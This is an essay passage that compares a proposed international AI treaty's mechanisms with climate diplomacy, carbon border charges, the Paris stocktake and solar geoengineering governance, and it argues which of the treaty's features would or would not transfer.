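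The remaining incentive is access to markets. In 2026 the European Union began applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. Because identical products can produce very different emissions, the charge is based on reported emissions or standard estimates. The EU's trading partners resent it, and trade has become an issue in the wider climate talks. Officials from the COP31 presidency told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had finally accepted a mention of fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to trade provisions. An AI treaty that made membership valuable would be an encouraging example, but the ozone treaty already provides one, with rules better suited to traded goods.

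### Limits that tighten with evidence

Negotiators might also copy the AI draft's method of updating its limits quickly when the evidence changes. The Paris Agreement has half of such a system. Every five years, a review called the global stocktake measures collective progress, and countries are supposed to take the results into account in their next pledges. The next review is due in 2028.

Faster science would not close the gap between the review and the pledges. The draft that failed in Antalya acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C, but governments still disagreed about what to do. They even had to negotiate the role of the UN's climate science panel in the 2028 review. The New Indian Express' *COP-out* describes a compromise that eased India's concerns about a rushed assessment. Governments bargain over scientific advice once it might lead to obligations, and they would probably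 do the same with advice from an AI treaty's experts.

The AI draft's rule would work badly for the climate because it lets any single Council member stop an emergency change from lasting. That may be tolerable with two members, but with nearly 200, somebody would veto every attempt to tighten the rules. The ozone treaty's binding votes are a better model. Climate negotiators have known about them since the beginning but have been unwilling to give up their vetoes.

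Much of this is because the costs fall on different people. An AI halt would fall mainly on a few companies, which a government could compensate, while everyone else kept the AI services they already had. Carbon limits affect how people heat their homes, travel and farm, so governments must keep voters' support through many elections. Climate harm also builds up gradually, so another year's delay never looks decisive, whereas a government that feared an escaped superintelligence could not assume it was safe to wait.

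### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering raises a climate problem much more like the one AI poses. It would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely with aircraft that release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it forms tiny reflective droplets. Volcanoes show that this works. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released roughly 15 million tonnes of the gas in 1991, and the world cooled by about half a degree for a year or so. Deliberate cooling would not reduce carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep acidifying, and it could change rainfall.

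Solar geoengineering could cost as little as a few billion dollars a year at first, according to estimates. Many governments could afford that, although they would first need suitable aircraft. The country that wants the most cooling could therefore impose it on everyone, which economists call the free-driver problem. This reverses the free-rider problem that keeps carbon cuts too small, in which each country waits for others to act. A geoengineering treaty would have to restrain the countries keenest to act, as an AI treaty would.

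| Question | Carbon emissions | Solar geoengineering | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cause the problem? | Everyone who burns fuel | Perhaps a dozen governments | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| What is the temptation? | To leave the work to others | To act alone | To act alone |
| When would others notice? | Within a year or two, from fuel records | Within weeks of a large release | Perhaps only after someone had finished the model |
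| Could they still respond? | Yes, because damage builds slowly | Yes, because the droplets fall out within a year or two | Possibly not |

The last two rows show why geoengineering is the easier problem. Satellites and ground instruments would detect the droplets, and the aircraft would have to keep flying, so a violator could not finish before other countries had time to respond. Inspectors would therefore not need to search for secret preparations nearly as thoroughly as the AI draft requires.

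The draft's system of three bands for training runs would transfer well. Researchers might be free to release a few kilograms, larger trials would need advance notice and approval, and any release large enough to cool the climate measurably would need a joint decision by countries. The threshold would also have a firmer basis than it does for AI, because cooling depends fairly directly on the quantity released, while the link between compute and danger keeps changing.

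A council of only the United States and China would be a poor choice. India has the means to develop a geoengineering programme and, with its deadly heatwaves, a strong motive, and it would be unlikely to accept a ban written by those two countries. Governments also disagree about the goal, which they might not do over an escaped superintelligence. Some see geoengineering as a reckless experiment and others as a possible rescue. In 2019 and 2024 they could not even agree to have the UN study it. If warming continues on its present course, the hard question will be who sets the temperature, and a treaty designed to halt an activity has no procedure for deciding that.

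The AI draft's use of force against forbidden activity would be dangerous if applied to geoengineering. Bombing a data centre stops a forbidden training run and leaves the world no worse off than before the run began. But if an attack destroyed the aircraft of a geoengineering programme that had run for decades, the warming the programme had masked would return within a few years, much faster than people or ecosystems could adapt. Any treaty that allowed deployment would have to require that it continue through wars and changes of government, or that it be reduced slowly.
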